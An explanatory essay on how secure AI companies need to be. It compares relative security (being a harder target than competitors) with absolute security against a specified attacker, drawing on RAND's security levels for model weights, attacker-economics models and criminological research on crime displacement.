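# Relative and Absolute Security at AI Companies: When Being Harder to Attack Than Competitors Is Enough

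## What it means for an AI company to be secure enough

Companies that develop advanced AI models have to guard against theft by outsiders and misuse by customers who want dangerous help from the models. No company can stop every attempt, so each needs a way to decide when its protection is good enough. It can compare itself with its competitors, on the theory that attackers will go after an easier target, or it can specify an attacker and ask whether that attacker would fail. A company can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

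Security professionals often use a joke to explain the comparison with competitors. Two hikers are running from a bear, and one says he doesn't have to outrun the bear, only the other hiker. According to SecurityWeek's *Bears, Hikers and Security Analogies*, the lesson for businesses is that a company doesn't need perfect security, only better security than the next company.

The joke works only if there is one bear, it wants only one meal, and it does not care which hiker it eats. In *Meaning Behind The Proverb “I Don’t Have to Outrun The Bear”*, which his child recorded for a university folklore archive in 2020, a retired physician explains that a bear that gets one man will not keep running to get the other. He also used to apply the joke to exams graded on a curve, where a student with one wrong answer gets full marks if everyone else has two. The joke fits those exams because a curve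 ranks students against each other. Whether it also fits burglary or espionage depends on the attacker.

The SecurityWeek columnist calls the analogy "partially right, but mostly terribly wrong," and estimates that about 80 percent of the attacks companies see on their alerting systems are opportunistic or only moderately determined, while the rest come from attackers who will keep trying until they succeed. The 80 percent figure is one practitioner's guess, but the security field has long distinguished between opportunistic and determined attackers.

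### Relative and absolute security

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, used the terms "relative security" and "absolute security" in *Sony Made It Easy, but Any of Us Could Get Hacked* (2014), an essay on the break-in at Sony Pictures that the FBI blamed on North Korea. He sorted attackers by skill and focus. The thieves who broke into the retailer Home Depot wanted a big database of credit card numbers, which they could have got from any large retailer, so better protection at Home Depot would have sent them elsewhere. Against an unfocused attacker, Schneier said in a conference session reported in *What Bruce Schneier Learned from the Sony Breach*, "you just have to be more secure than your neighbor." The Sony attackers wanted to break into Sony in particular, so the company needed absolute security, meaning defenses better than the attackers' skills, regardless of how it compared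 with other companies. "We're much better at such relative security than we are at absolute security," Schneier wrote in the essay.

A company's relative security is how hard it is to attack compared with the other targets an attacker could choose. A company is secure in the absolute sense if a specified attacker, with specified resources and time, would probably fail. The appropriate test depends on the attacker. An opportunistic attacker wants some gain and will take it from whichever target is easiest. A targeting attacker wants what a particular company holds and will not accept a substitute, meaning another model or company that would serve nearly as well.

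An absolute security standard specifies an attacker, a period, and a chance of failure the company will accept. Without these details, a claim like "secure against criminals" means very little, because it could describe a system that would hold off one gang for a week. The standard does not require perfect security. Schneier thinks every network is vulnerable to an attacker with enough skill, money and motivation, and a standard nobody could meet would not help anyone make decisions.

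The period and the chance of failure matter because the chance that at least one attack succeeds grows with the number of attempts. If each operation against a company independently has a 5 percent chance of success, the company has a 95 percent chance of surviving one operation, but only about a 60 percent chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of surviving ten. A company that expects many attempts will badly overestimate its security if it considers only its chance of surviving one.

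Comparing a company with its competitors requires none of these numbers, which is probably much of the appeal. But being harder to attack than competitors is enough only if the attacker would take something else instead.

### Why a stolen model is different from a misused one

A trained AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, describes the weights as massive matrices that sit mostly in data centers, though some researchers have also kept copies on their laptops.

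A model's weights contain nearly everything its developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), a study from the research organization RAND, focuses on them for that reason. It cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two 2023 models. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Reproducing such a model without stealing it takes data, computing power and know-how, whereas a thief needs only enough computing power to run it and a description of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND study, also notes that anyone who obtains the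 weights can use the model's capabilities at once, with no further research.

A stolen copy also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. When customers use a model through the company's own service, the company can filter requests and answers, monitor for suspicious patterns, check who holds an account and close it. A thief running the weights on their own computers faces none of these controls. The model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can soon remove that safeguard too. Lahav and Nevo, in *The AI Security Landscape*, say it is fairly straightforward to remove many safety measures once someone has access to the system itself. Thiergart adds that the developer can no longer control who uses the model or for what.

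A developer cannot get a stolen model back. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The same is true if a thief publishes them. In 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time.

Misuse through the company's own service differs from theft because the customer may get an answer that does great harm, but he doesn't get the weights. The company can study what happened, tighten its filters and refuse the next customer who tries the same thing. A company might therefore reasonably tolerate a higher chance of failure per attempt for some kinds of misuse than for theft, where one success is permanent. This reasoning doesn't extend very far, since some dangerous answers are as irreversible as a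 leak.

Some cases, such as distillation, fall in between. In distillation, an outsider uses a model's answers to train a different model with similar abilities. The outsider never accesses the weights and may look like an ordinary customer. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accuse AI companies based in China of doing this to leading American models. RAND's study counts distillation as a threat to the weights but excludes other misuse of a company's service.

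### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

Nevo and colleagues also supplied the terms most people still use to state an absolute standard for securing weights. Drawing on published sources and interviews with 32 experts, they defined five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and a matching security level for each (SL1 to SL5). The table lists both.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | What RAND claims for the matching level |
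|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, for several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | SL3 can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
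| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, for a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | SL4 can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | One could plausibly claim that SL5 thwarts most such operations |

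People, time, money and prior access define each class, and the short labels are only illustrations. Each class includes the abilities of all the classes below it. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, so a company that is one level short of the security it needs may be far short of it.

RAND is less confident about SL5 than about the lower levels. It says SL1 through SL4 "can likely" stop the attackers they are meant for, but only that SL5 plausibly could, and in 2024 it thought nobody could yet build SL5. There are also gaps at lower levels. For example, SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

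The levels are based on a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. The experts judged eight of the 38 likely infeasible for anyone below OC4 but feasible for states. Nevo and colleagues warn that in most cases weakness against a single vector is enough to compromise an organization, and that heavy spending on one category does not make up for neglect of another. A company can therefore be more secure than its competitors in almost every respect and still be compromised through one weakness.

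The scheme is not a complete absolute standard. It describes the attacker in detail, but it gives the chance of failure only as "likely" or "plausibly," and the periods in the table are the length of one operation, not how long a company must hold out. The experts' feasibility scores also refer to a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success is higher when there are many. A company that aims for SL3 still has to decide how long it must last and how much risk it will accept. RAND says it did not intend the levels as a standard or a compliance regime. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly describe their extension of the scheme as a guide to what protecting a given asset from a given adversary would probably take, and they let the organization choose the asset and the adversary.

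People have nonetheless used the levels as goals. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) draft a standard around RAND's top class of attacker, an operation with 1,000 people, years of effort and a budget of up to $1 billion. One company policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its lists of measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the same attacker classes but now call the levels for model weights WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a new set of levels for research know-how.

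Journalists use the scale too. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays that both companies were at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below SL3. The companies are close together in both accounts, so a government would learn very little from comparing them about whether a foreign state could steal from them. The absolute rating helps answer that question, because even a system that fully meets SL3 is not meant to stop a state.

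### The questions to ask, in order

One way to judge whether a company is secure enough is to start from the conditions implied by the joke. Checking them in the right order matters because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary.

1. Who attacks? There is rarely only one bear. The same company may face amateurs, criminal groups, its own employees and foreign intelligence services, and being a harder target than its competitors may turn away the criminals without affecting the intelligence services at all. The remaining questions need a separate answer for each attacker.

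2. What do they want? It could be money, a capable model of any make, one particular model, a single dangerous answer, or harm to the company itself. Sony had been infuriating hackers since 2005, Schneier writes, when it put malicious software on its music CDs. People with a grudge against Sony cannot satisfy it at another studio. For an attacker of this kind the comparison with competitors is beside the point, and only an absolute standard will do.

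3. Is there a substitute? Nevo and colleagues list, among the considerations that should determine a model's security level, whether comparable capabilities are already available by other means. If anyone can download an equally good model, a thief who only wants a good model has little reason to break in. A company whose model is well ahead of all others cannot count on this.

4. Can they attack more than one target? A bear that has eaten may stop, but a thief who has copied one company's weights is free to try the next. Intelligence services are especially well placed to do so. They build tools and reuse them, so that by RAND's account one more operation costs them much less than the total bill would suggest, and the leading states can run more than 100 operations of the OC4 class in a year. Against an attacker with that capacity, being the harder target may only mean being robbed later.

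5. Who bears the loss? At Sony, in Schneier's view, the worst invasion of privacy happened to ordinary employees who had merely used the company's email. RAND accepts that companies may reasonably reach very different conclusions about security when they answer mainly for their own economic well-being, but sees a problem when the consequences reach the wider society. If criminals pass over one AI company and steal an equally dangerous model from its competitor, the company they passed over has lost nothing, and the public is in the same danger as before. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, conclude that the US government should treat the security of the leading AI developers as a national security responsibility and not leave it to them as a business decision.

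## Working out whether an attacker would settle for another target

Whether an attacker would settle for another target depends on how much he expects to gain from each. His expected gain from a target is q × V − C, where q is the chance that an attack succeeds, V is the value of success to him, and C is the cost of trying, whether or not he succeeds. This is the average he would gain per attempt if he could repeat the attack many times.

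Security measures lower q and raise C. A company has much less control over V, because every AI company is trying to build a better model, and a better model is worth more to a thief.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, uses much the same calculation for criminals. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, he argues that an attack makes sense for someone who wants money only if the average gain exceeds the cost, and that people usually get both figures wrong. The average has to include failed attacks. The cost has to include finding the victim and turning what was stolen into money, which is often the hardest part.

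Under the formula, a company can avoid attack in two ways. The first is deterrence, where q × V is less than C, so attacking the company is not worthwhile even if there are no other targets. The second is relative security, where another target offers the attacker a larger expected gain and he can attack only one.

Absolute security is about whether the attacker would fail, so it depends on q. Deterrence is close to this, but it also depends on how much the attacker would gain. A company that stops nineteen attacks out of twenty may still be worth attacking if the prize is big enough, and a badly protected company with nothing worth stealing deters everyone.

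### An example with two companies

Suppose attacks on AI company A succeed 20 percent of the time and attacks on company B succeed 40 percent of the time, so A is better protected. An opportunist would be equally happy with either company's model. A foreign state wants the most capable model it can get, and A's is more capable. All the numbers in the table are invented, and the units don't matter.

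| Attacker | Target | Chance of success (q) | Value (V) | Cost (C) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | A | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Opportunist | B | 0.4 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| State | A | 0.2 | 1,000 | 20 | 180 |
| State | B | 0.4 | 300 | 20 | 100 |

The opportunist picks B. If he has time for only one attack, A is safe from him because it is better protected than B. The state picks A, even though A is twice as hard to break into, because the state values A's model more than three times as much as B's.

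When both companies cost the same to attack, C drops out of the comparison and only q × V matters. With half B's q, A is the less attractive target only while its model is worth less than twice as much as B's. In general, if a company's model is worth k times as much as its competitor's, an attacker of this kind will prefer the competitor only if the company's q is less than 1/k of the competitor's. For the state in the example to prefer B, A would have to bring its q below 0.12.

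Even then, A would only be the state's second choice. An attack on A at q = 0.12 still has an expected gain of 100. To deter the state, A would have to get q below 0.02, a tenth of where it started, or make the attack cost more than 200. Deterring the opportunist only takes a q below 0.1. A company could therefore halve its q, see opportunists lose interest, and conclude that its security was working, while the state would still have a large expected gain from attacking.

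The state would fail against A four times out of five, so A might pass a loosely worded absolute standard that requires only that the attacker "would probably fail." But the state can try again. If each attempt is independent and A learns nothing from the failures, the state needs five attempts on average, which cost it 100 in total for a model worth 1,000. Repetition does not change the condition for deterrence, because trying until the attack succeeds is worthwhile exactly when a single attempt is.

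The example gives the state the same chances of success as the opportunist. A state that spends twenty times as much on an attack would presumably succeed more often, so the example probably understates the risk to both companies.

### When the attacker only wants the weakest target

In *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) model the opportunist's side of this example as a game between defenders, called the weakest-target game. The attacker always compromises the player with the lowest level of protection and leaves the others unharmed. If several players tie for the lowest level, the attacker compromises all of them.

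Each player chooses a protection level e between 0 and 1 and pays a price b for each unit of it. An attack comes with probability p and costs its victim L. Players can also buy self-insurance, such as backups, which reduces the damage from an attack but not its chance of success. Without self-insurance, the least protected player expects to lose p × L plus the b × e it spent on protection, while the others lose only what they spent on protection.

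No fixed set of choices is stable in this game. If all the players are at the same level, any one of them can escape the attack entirely by spending slightly more than the rest. The others then have the same reason to overtake that player. Nobody wants to be far above the minimum, because a small lead protects a player as well as a large one. Once protection becomes expensive enough, a player does better to spend nothing and accept the attack. Grossklags and colleagues find that in the only equilibrium, the players choose their levels at random, so nobody can predict who will be the weakest.

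The formulas for this equilibrium imply that companies spend the whole benefit of security on getting ahead of each other. If two identical companies each face an expected loss pL of 10 and a protection price b of 20, and self-insurance is too expensive to use, each picks a protection level at random between 0 and 0.5 and spends 5 on average. Each is the weaker of the two half the time, so it also expects to lose 5 to attacks. The total is 10, which is what it would have lost by spending nothing and always being the victim. With ten companies, each spends 9 on average and expects to lose 1, so the total is again 10.

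In a more hopeful version, the attack on the weakest player can fail, and is more likely to fail if that player is better protected. If protection costs no more than self-insurance, the only possible stable outcome in which players don't randomize is that everyone buys full protection and nobody is compromised. Competing to avoid being the weakest pushes every player up to absolute security. But this can happen only if full protection exists, and in 2024 RAND thought nobody could yet build a system that would stop the most capable states.

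How well does the weakest-target game describe AI companies? Grossklags and colleagues had in mind attackers who want access to any set of machines with as little effort as possible, for example to send spam. Such an attacker values all machines about equally, can tell which are weakest, and has no reason to attack the rest. They also suggest the game could describe a disgruntled employee looking for the easiest way to damage an employer's network, but in that case the targets are machines inside one company.

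The game poorly describes the theft of the best models from a few famous AI companies, because those models differ in value and a thief need not stop at the weakest company. It fits better when several companies offer models that would serve an attacker about equally well and the attacker needs only one. Self-insurance also does little against theft of weights, because a backup does nothing about the stolen copy.

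### When the attacker can take more than one target

The opportunist in the example had time for only one attack. If he has time for two, he attacks B and then A, because A also offers him a positive gain. The state has far more people and money, so it can attack both from the start and expect to gain 280, since it still wants A's model after copying B's.

A second model may be worth less to an attacker who already has the first. Suppose the state has stolen A's model, and B's would now add only 100 instead of 300. An attack on B still yields 0.4 × 100 − 20, or 20. The state leaves B alone only if B's model would add less than 50. If it steals B's model first, it leaves A alone only if A's model would add less than 100, which seems unlikely when A's is better.

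B's model is a good enough substitute for A's if, once the attacker has B's, the extra value of A's no longer covers the cost of going after it. Being able to do some of the same things isn't enough by itself. How good a substitute has to be also depends on the attacker's costs, so a model that satisfies a criminal with a small budget may not satisfy an intelligence service.

*How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) models a thief who has found an unreported flaw in software that many organizations use. He can rob them one after another until somebody discovers the flaw and the software's maker fixes it. He goes on to the next victim as long as the expected loot exceeds the expected punishment.

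If all the victims are alike, the flaw is worth the thief's expected profit per theft divided by the chance that each theft exposes the flaw. If a theft brings in 10 on average and has a 20 percent chance of exposing the flaw, the flaw is worth 50 to him. If the victims double that chance to 40 percent, it is worth 25. Defenders can halve what a thief expects to take without getting better at stopping him the first time, as long as they notice what he did and tell each other.

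When the victims differ, Schechter and Smith give each organization two goals: to make an attack on it less profitable and to be the last target the thief would choose. These correspond closely to deterrence and relative security. In their model, being last helps only because the thief may be stopped before he reaches that organization.

How well being the hardest target protects a company depends heavily on how many other victims there are. Suppose a thief uses the same flaw against one company after another, and each theft has a 30 percent chance of exposing it. The last of twenty victims has only about a 0.1 percent chance (0.7 to the nineteenth power) that the thief is still at work when its turn comes. For the last of five, the chance is 24 percent. There are thousands of banks and retailers, but few companies have the most capable AI models, so being the hardest target is much weaker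 protection for an AI company, even with the same margin over the next company.

A thief might also attack everyone at once, before anyone can fix the flaw. Schechter and Smith assume that every extra target adds to the risk of getting caught and that a thief who gets caught loses everything he has taken. He therefore stops when the added risk of one more target outweighs its loot. With five equally valuable targets, their formula implies that he goes on to the fifth unless each target adds at least one-ninth, or about 11 percentage points, to his chance of losing everything. That is a lot for each company to add, and if they all use the same defenses, each company after the first adds very little.

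For stolen weights even this calculation is too optimistic, because a thief who gets caught doesn't lose the copies he has already sent elsewhere. A state's operatives also have little to fear from a court in the victim's country. Schechter and Smith say the true challenge for governments is ensuring that thieves in other jurisdictions face some punishment. Under the rule for going on to the next victim, a thief who faces none would attack any company that has something worth taking and some chance of losing it.

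A state may still hold back because every operation risks exposing a flaw that it would like to use again, perhaps against a target it cares about more. This risk counts toward C, and for a rare and valuable flaw it could be large. It also gives AI companies a good reason to share what they learn about attacks. Schechter and Smith argue that an organization with a reputation for passing on such information becomes a less attractive target, since robbing it makes the thief's later robberies harder.

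They set aside three other kinds of attacker: terrorists, insiders and competitors. Terrorists, like thieves, may go after many victims, but insiders usually commit one crime against one target, and competitors gain directly from a particular organization's losses. Against an insider, they write, an organization can compare the value of what it holds with the cost of breaking in. An employee of company A who wants to steal a model can steal A's, and it makes no difference to him how well company B protects its own. So only deterrence or absolute security works against him, even if he just wants money and has no particular interest in A's model.

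### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

The literature has a fairly good explanation for why most people with poor security never suffer much harm, based on the difference between attacks that scale and attacks that don't.

An attack is scalable if the attacker can reach twice as many people for much less than twice the cost. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a criminal who has the equipment to send five million fraudulent emails can send ten million at almost no extra cost. A non-scalable attack requires work on each target, so attacking twice as many costs twice as much. Any attack that requires research on the victim is non-scalable.

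Mass attacks can reach far more people than targeted ones for the same money. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) illustrates this with a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800. For that amount, an attacker who spends one hour on each victim and values her time at the minimum wage could reach 386 people, or about one for every 900,000 the spammer reached.

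The targeted attacker can't make up the difference by being more convincing. In one experiment that Herley cites, generic fraudulent emails fooled 16 percent of recipients and personalized ones fooled 72 percent, four and a half times as many. To match the spammer, she needs victims who are worth far more than average. This requires the value to be concentrated in a few targets, and she has to be able to tell from outside which ones they are.

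Fewer than 2 percent of people in the United States have above-average wealth, according to Herley's abstract, so a targeted attacker does best to ignore nearly everyone. Ordinary internet users escape harm, even with bad passwords, because they aren't worth an attacker's time.

The same argument leads to the opposite conclusion for an AI company, because targeted attacks are most profitable against victims whose value is concentrated and highly visible. A handful of companies have the most capable models, and they announce those models and publish the scores that show how good they are.

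Some evidence suggests that targeted attackers choose victims for what they hold. Olivier Thonnard and three colleagues, all current or former employees of the security company Symantec, studied who receives fraudulent emails aimed at particular people or organizations. Virus Bulletin's *Research paper profiles victims of targeted attacks* (2015) reports that large organizations working in national security and international affairs ran the highest risk. The study is more than a decade old and covers attempts rather than successful thefts, so it can't show how often anyone attacks AI companies. But the pattern is what one would expect if attackers consider V before q.

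The relative standard can be too strict for mass attackers, who go after a whole crowd of users without knowing anything about them individually. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that such an attack has to be profitable on average over everyone the attacker tries. For example, somebody who knows your dog's name might be able to guess your password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts are worth. Nobody runs the attack, so people who use their dog's name as a password are safe.

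This result contradicts the weakest-target game, in which the player with the least protection is always the victim. In a crowd, even the worst-protected user may escape if too few others are like him to make the attack worth running. The whole crowd's effort protects him. So a user facing this kind of attacker doesn't have to be more secure than his neighbor, since the attack may never happen.

Florêncio and Herley's argument assumes that the attacker wants only money, that he can't afford to study his victims one at a time, and that there are enough victims for averages to be meaningful. They exclude attackers who are after a particular person and the prolonged intrusions associated with intelligence services. None of the three assumptions holds for attempts to steal the weights of one of the world's best AI models. The company that holds those weights may still be one of many targets in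 attacks that reach everyone with an email address, and it benefits from other people's precautions against those attacks, as everyone does.

People in a crowd are also protected because attackers have trouble finding the few who are worth attacking. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley imagines that one target in 10,000 would be profitable and that an attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker then has to find an outward sign that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. Such strong signs are rare. Even mammograms, after decades of research, are positive only about 14.5 times as often for women who have cancer as for women who don't. An attacker who wants the best AI model in the world doesn't have this problem, because the press reports which model that is.

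AI companies may also be somewhat protected by the difficulty criminals have in turning what they steal into money. Herley notes that stolen bank passwords seem to sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar, because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers and the thief needs accomplices to move the money out before they do. Similarly, a criminal who has stolen a model's weights needs a buyer, or enough computing power to use the model himself. V may therefore be quite low for most criminals, whatever the weights cost to produce. A state that wants the model for its own use doesn't need a buyer, so its V is much closer to the model's full value.

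Herley says his economic argument fails if the gain is unlimited or the attack costs nothing. The old rule then applies again, and a defender has to block every possible attack. He thinks neither condition is ever fully met with criminals. When a state targets a leading AI model, the argument can fail even if the gain is limited, as long as the gain is so much larger than the cost that the attack is worthwhile at any realistic q.

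The cost of attacks may also be falling. Vauda's blog post *Failure got cheap* argues that when this cost falls by a factor of a thousand, an attacker has to decide how many attempts to make rather than which target to select. In the example, if C falls from 1 to 0.001, B is still the opportunist's best target, but attacking A as well costs him almost nothing. To deter him, A now needs a q below 0.0001, whereas a q below 0.1 was enough at the old cost.

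Costs are falling unevenly, though. Vauda points out that one broker still offers up to $7 million for a complete set of flaws that gives control of an iPhone. If cheap attacks get cheaper while the best ones stay expensive, opportunists will be the first attackers who no longer have to choose between targets. This would weaken relative security against the attackers it works best on.

### What the attacker can see

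All these calculations use the attacker's estimate of q, which may be quite different from the true value. A company's better protection sends an attacker elsewhere only if he can tell that it is better.

Suppose the opportunist can't tell A from B. He knows that one of them has a q of 0.2 and the other 0.4, so he expects 0.3 × 10 − 1, or 2, from either, and picks one at random. A then gets half of the attacks, even though an attack on A is half as likely to succeed. A's protection still makes the attacks it receives fail more often, but A gets no benefit from having a weaker competitor. It would get that benefit only if it let attackers see how well protected it is, or if they found out by trying.

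AI companies have good reasons to keep the details of their defenses secret and equally good commercial reasons to publicize how capable their models are. An attacker choosing between companies can therefore estimate V fairly well but can only guess at q. This probably pushes attackers toward the company with the best model more strongly than the table suggests.

The companies may not know their own q very well either. In the weakest-target game each company has a single level of protection, but a real company has many possible ways in, and an attacker needs only one. If two companies look equally secure and somebody finds a flaw that only one of them has, that company could suddenly become much easier to attack than the other.

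Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore studied this problem in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009). Their model has one defender, who faces many possible attacks and has only a rough idea of which would be cheapest to carry out. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest attack that the defender hasn't blocked, as long as it is still profitable. The defender sees what happened and can block that attack before the next round.

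Böhme and Moore show that a defender who is unsure where the weakest link is may do better to wait for attacks before adding some defenses. Blocking everything in advance spends money on stopping attacks that nobody was going to try, while leaving some gaps lets the defender learn from attacks which ones matter. It can therefore be rational to spend too little to stop every attack, even when good defenses are available and don't depend on what anyone else does. Waiting is less attractive when the defender has a clearer idea of where attacks will come from, or when adding a defense later costs much more than building it in from the start.

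This is a respectable argument for a kind of security that many people would call negligent, and it probably describes how a lot of companies behave. It depends on the model's assumptions that each successful attack takes only a fraction of what the defender has, that the defender notices the attack, and that there is another round in which to do better. Payment card fraud, one of the paper's case studies, fits these assumptions well, because a bank can lose a little money to a new kind of fraud and then block it.

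An AI company can sometimes learn from misuse of its service in the same way, but a thief who copies its weights takes everything of value the first time, perhaps without anybody noticing. What the company learns from the theft may help it protect its next model, but it could have protected the stolen one only if somebody had found the weakest link before the thief did.

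## What research on crime shows about offenders who move to easier targets

An attacker who compares expected gains will switch targets when one gets harder and another is still worth attacking. Criminologists have studied for decades whether real offenders do this, to learn whether locks, cameras and patrols reduce crime or only move it around. They call this displacement. They also look for the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls among targets that nobody protected.

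A company that protects itself sends its attackers to its competitors if offenders always move to easier targets, but if many of them give up instead, the company becomes safer without making anyone else worse off.

### How researchers look for displacement

An offender who meets a new obstacle can change the place, time, target, method or offence. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review of studies published up to March 2021, gives examples of each. Some offenders waited out police patrols they thought were temporary. After a scheme to mark household property, burglars broke into fewer homes and more businesses. Pirates changed their tactics when shipping became better guarded. In one place where residents installed anti-burglary devices, robbery and vehicle theft increased.

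The reviewers also list a sixth kind, in which new people take up the crime. After the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking by getting smugglers past checks or supplying information and access cards.

Most studies look only for crime that moves to another place. Researchers count crimes before and after a prevention scheme in the treated area, the area around it, and a similar control area that the scheme shouldn't affect. Changes in the control area suggest what would have happened without the scheme.

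Suppose burglaries fall from 200 a year to 120 in the treated area and from 200 to 180 in the control area. Without the scheme, the treated area would probably have had 180 too, so the scheme seems to have prevented 60. In the surrounding area, burglaries rise from 100 to 105, when the same 10% fall as in the control area would have brought them to 90. Those 15 additional burglaries suggest that a quarter of the prevented ones moved there, which leaves a net reduction of 45. If burglaries in the surrounding area had instead fallen to 80, the 10 fewer than expected would count as diffusion.

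This method can miss a lot of displacement. A burglar who starts working in another city or takes up internet fraud disappears from all three counts and appears to have stopped offending. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, warns that published figures may be too low for this reason.

### How often crime moves

The best-known figures come from *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), which reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. This approach tries to change the setting of a crime, for example with better locks or lighting, rather than the offender. The evaluations included 574 checks for displacement or diffusion, with displacement found in 26 percent and diffusion in 27 percent. The table shows the breakdown from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's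 guide, which covers 572 of the checks.

| What the offender might change | Number of checks | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

These percentages measure how often reviewers found evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, not how much crime moved, so a small shift counts as much as a large one. Two reviewers read each evaluation, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which recommends treating the results as a general guide. Some evaluations contributed several checks.

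The even split between displacement and diffusion also depends heavily on the checks for a change of place, which make up almost half the total. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared 28 percent of the time and diffusion 17 percent. Changes of target are most relevant to an AI company that wants to know whether attackers will go to a competitor. There is less evidence on those changes, and displacement was the more common result.

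Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare changes in crime nearby with changes in the treated area. When crime did move nearby, less of it moved than the project had prevented, so on average the projects still reduced crime. This finding matters more than the 26 percent figure because it measures the size of the effect.

Reviews of policing reached similar conclusions. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of 16 studies in which police concentrated on particular places. Crime fell significantly in those places. The change in surrounding areas was not statistically significant, though it leaned towards diffusion of benefits. A later review pooled 20 studies of schemes covering larger areas and found no significant overall displacement or diffusion.

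The largest of the policing reviews covers 65 studies, 27 of them randomized trials, of policing in "hot spots," the small areas where crime is most concentrated. The Campbell Collaboration's summary of the review, *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime*, concludes that the benefits are more likely to spread to neighboring areas than crime is to move there.

Of the 69 studies in CREST's review that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55 percent) found some sign of it, about twice the rate in Guerette and Bowers. At least part of the gap probably comes from how the two reviews counted. CREST counted a study as positive even if it found displacement in only one of five checks, whereas Guerette and Bowers counted each check separately and would have recorded one positive out of five.

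CREST also reports diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that measured it. The share may be so high because researchers mostly measure diffusion where they already expect to find it. The reviewers caution that many of the studies have weak designs, and that far less is known about changes of target, method and offender than about changes of place. They say this gap matters for crimes such as terrorism, where offenders choose their targets and tactics carefully.

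### Why some offenders move and others give up

Offenders move to easier targets less often than one might expect because moving takes effort. A casual shoplifter whose local supermarket installs better security won't travel to a distant one. In one set of interviews, only 43 percent of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented them from committing an offence. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

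According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whether displacement occurs depends largely on how motivated the offender is, how familiar he is with other places and methods, and whether other suitable targets are nearby. Career criminals are more likely than opportunists to move, and more willing to learn new skills. People who steal for money tend to look for something else that pays about as well.

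In *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement*, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2021) used ten years of records on robberies and security guards at Italian bank branches. A guard lowered a branch's chance of being robbed by 35 to 40 percent, but over half of that reduction was offset by more robberies at nearby branches without guards. Robberies did not increase significantly at nearby branches that had guards.

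Bank branches are much alike to a robber, and the guards stood outside in uniform, so he could see which branches had them. Guarded branches did better partly because nearby branches had no guards, which makes this about the closest case in the crime literature to the two hikers and the bear.

The bank study also suggests that the reviews may have missed some displacement. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni divided Italy into squares of different sizes and looked for displacement within each square. They found it in squares one kilometer across or smaller, and no clear sign of it in larger ones. Researchers can't observe which targets an offender regards as alternatives, so they have to guess, and a wrong guess can hide real displacement.

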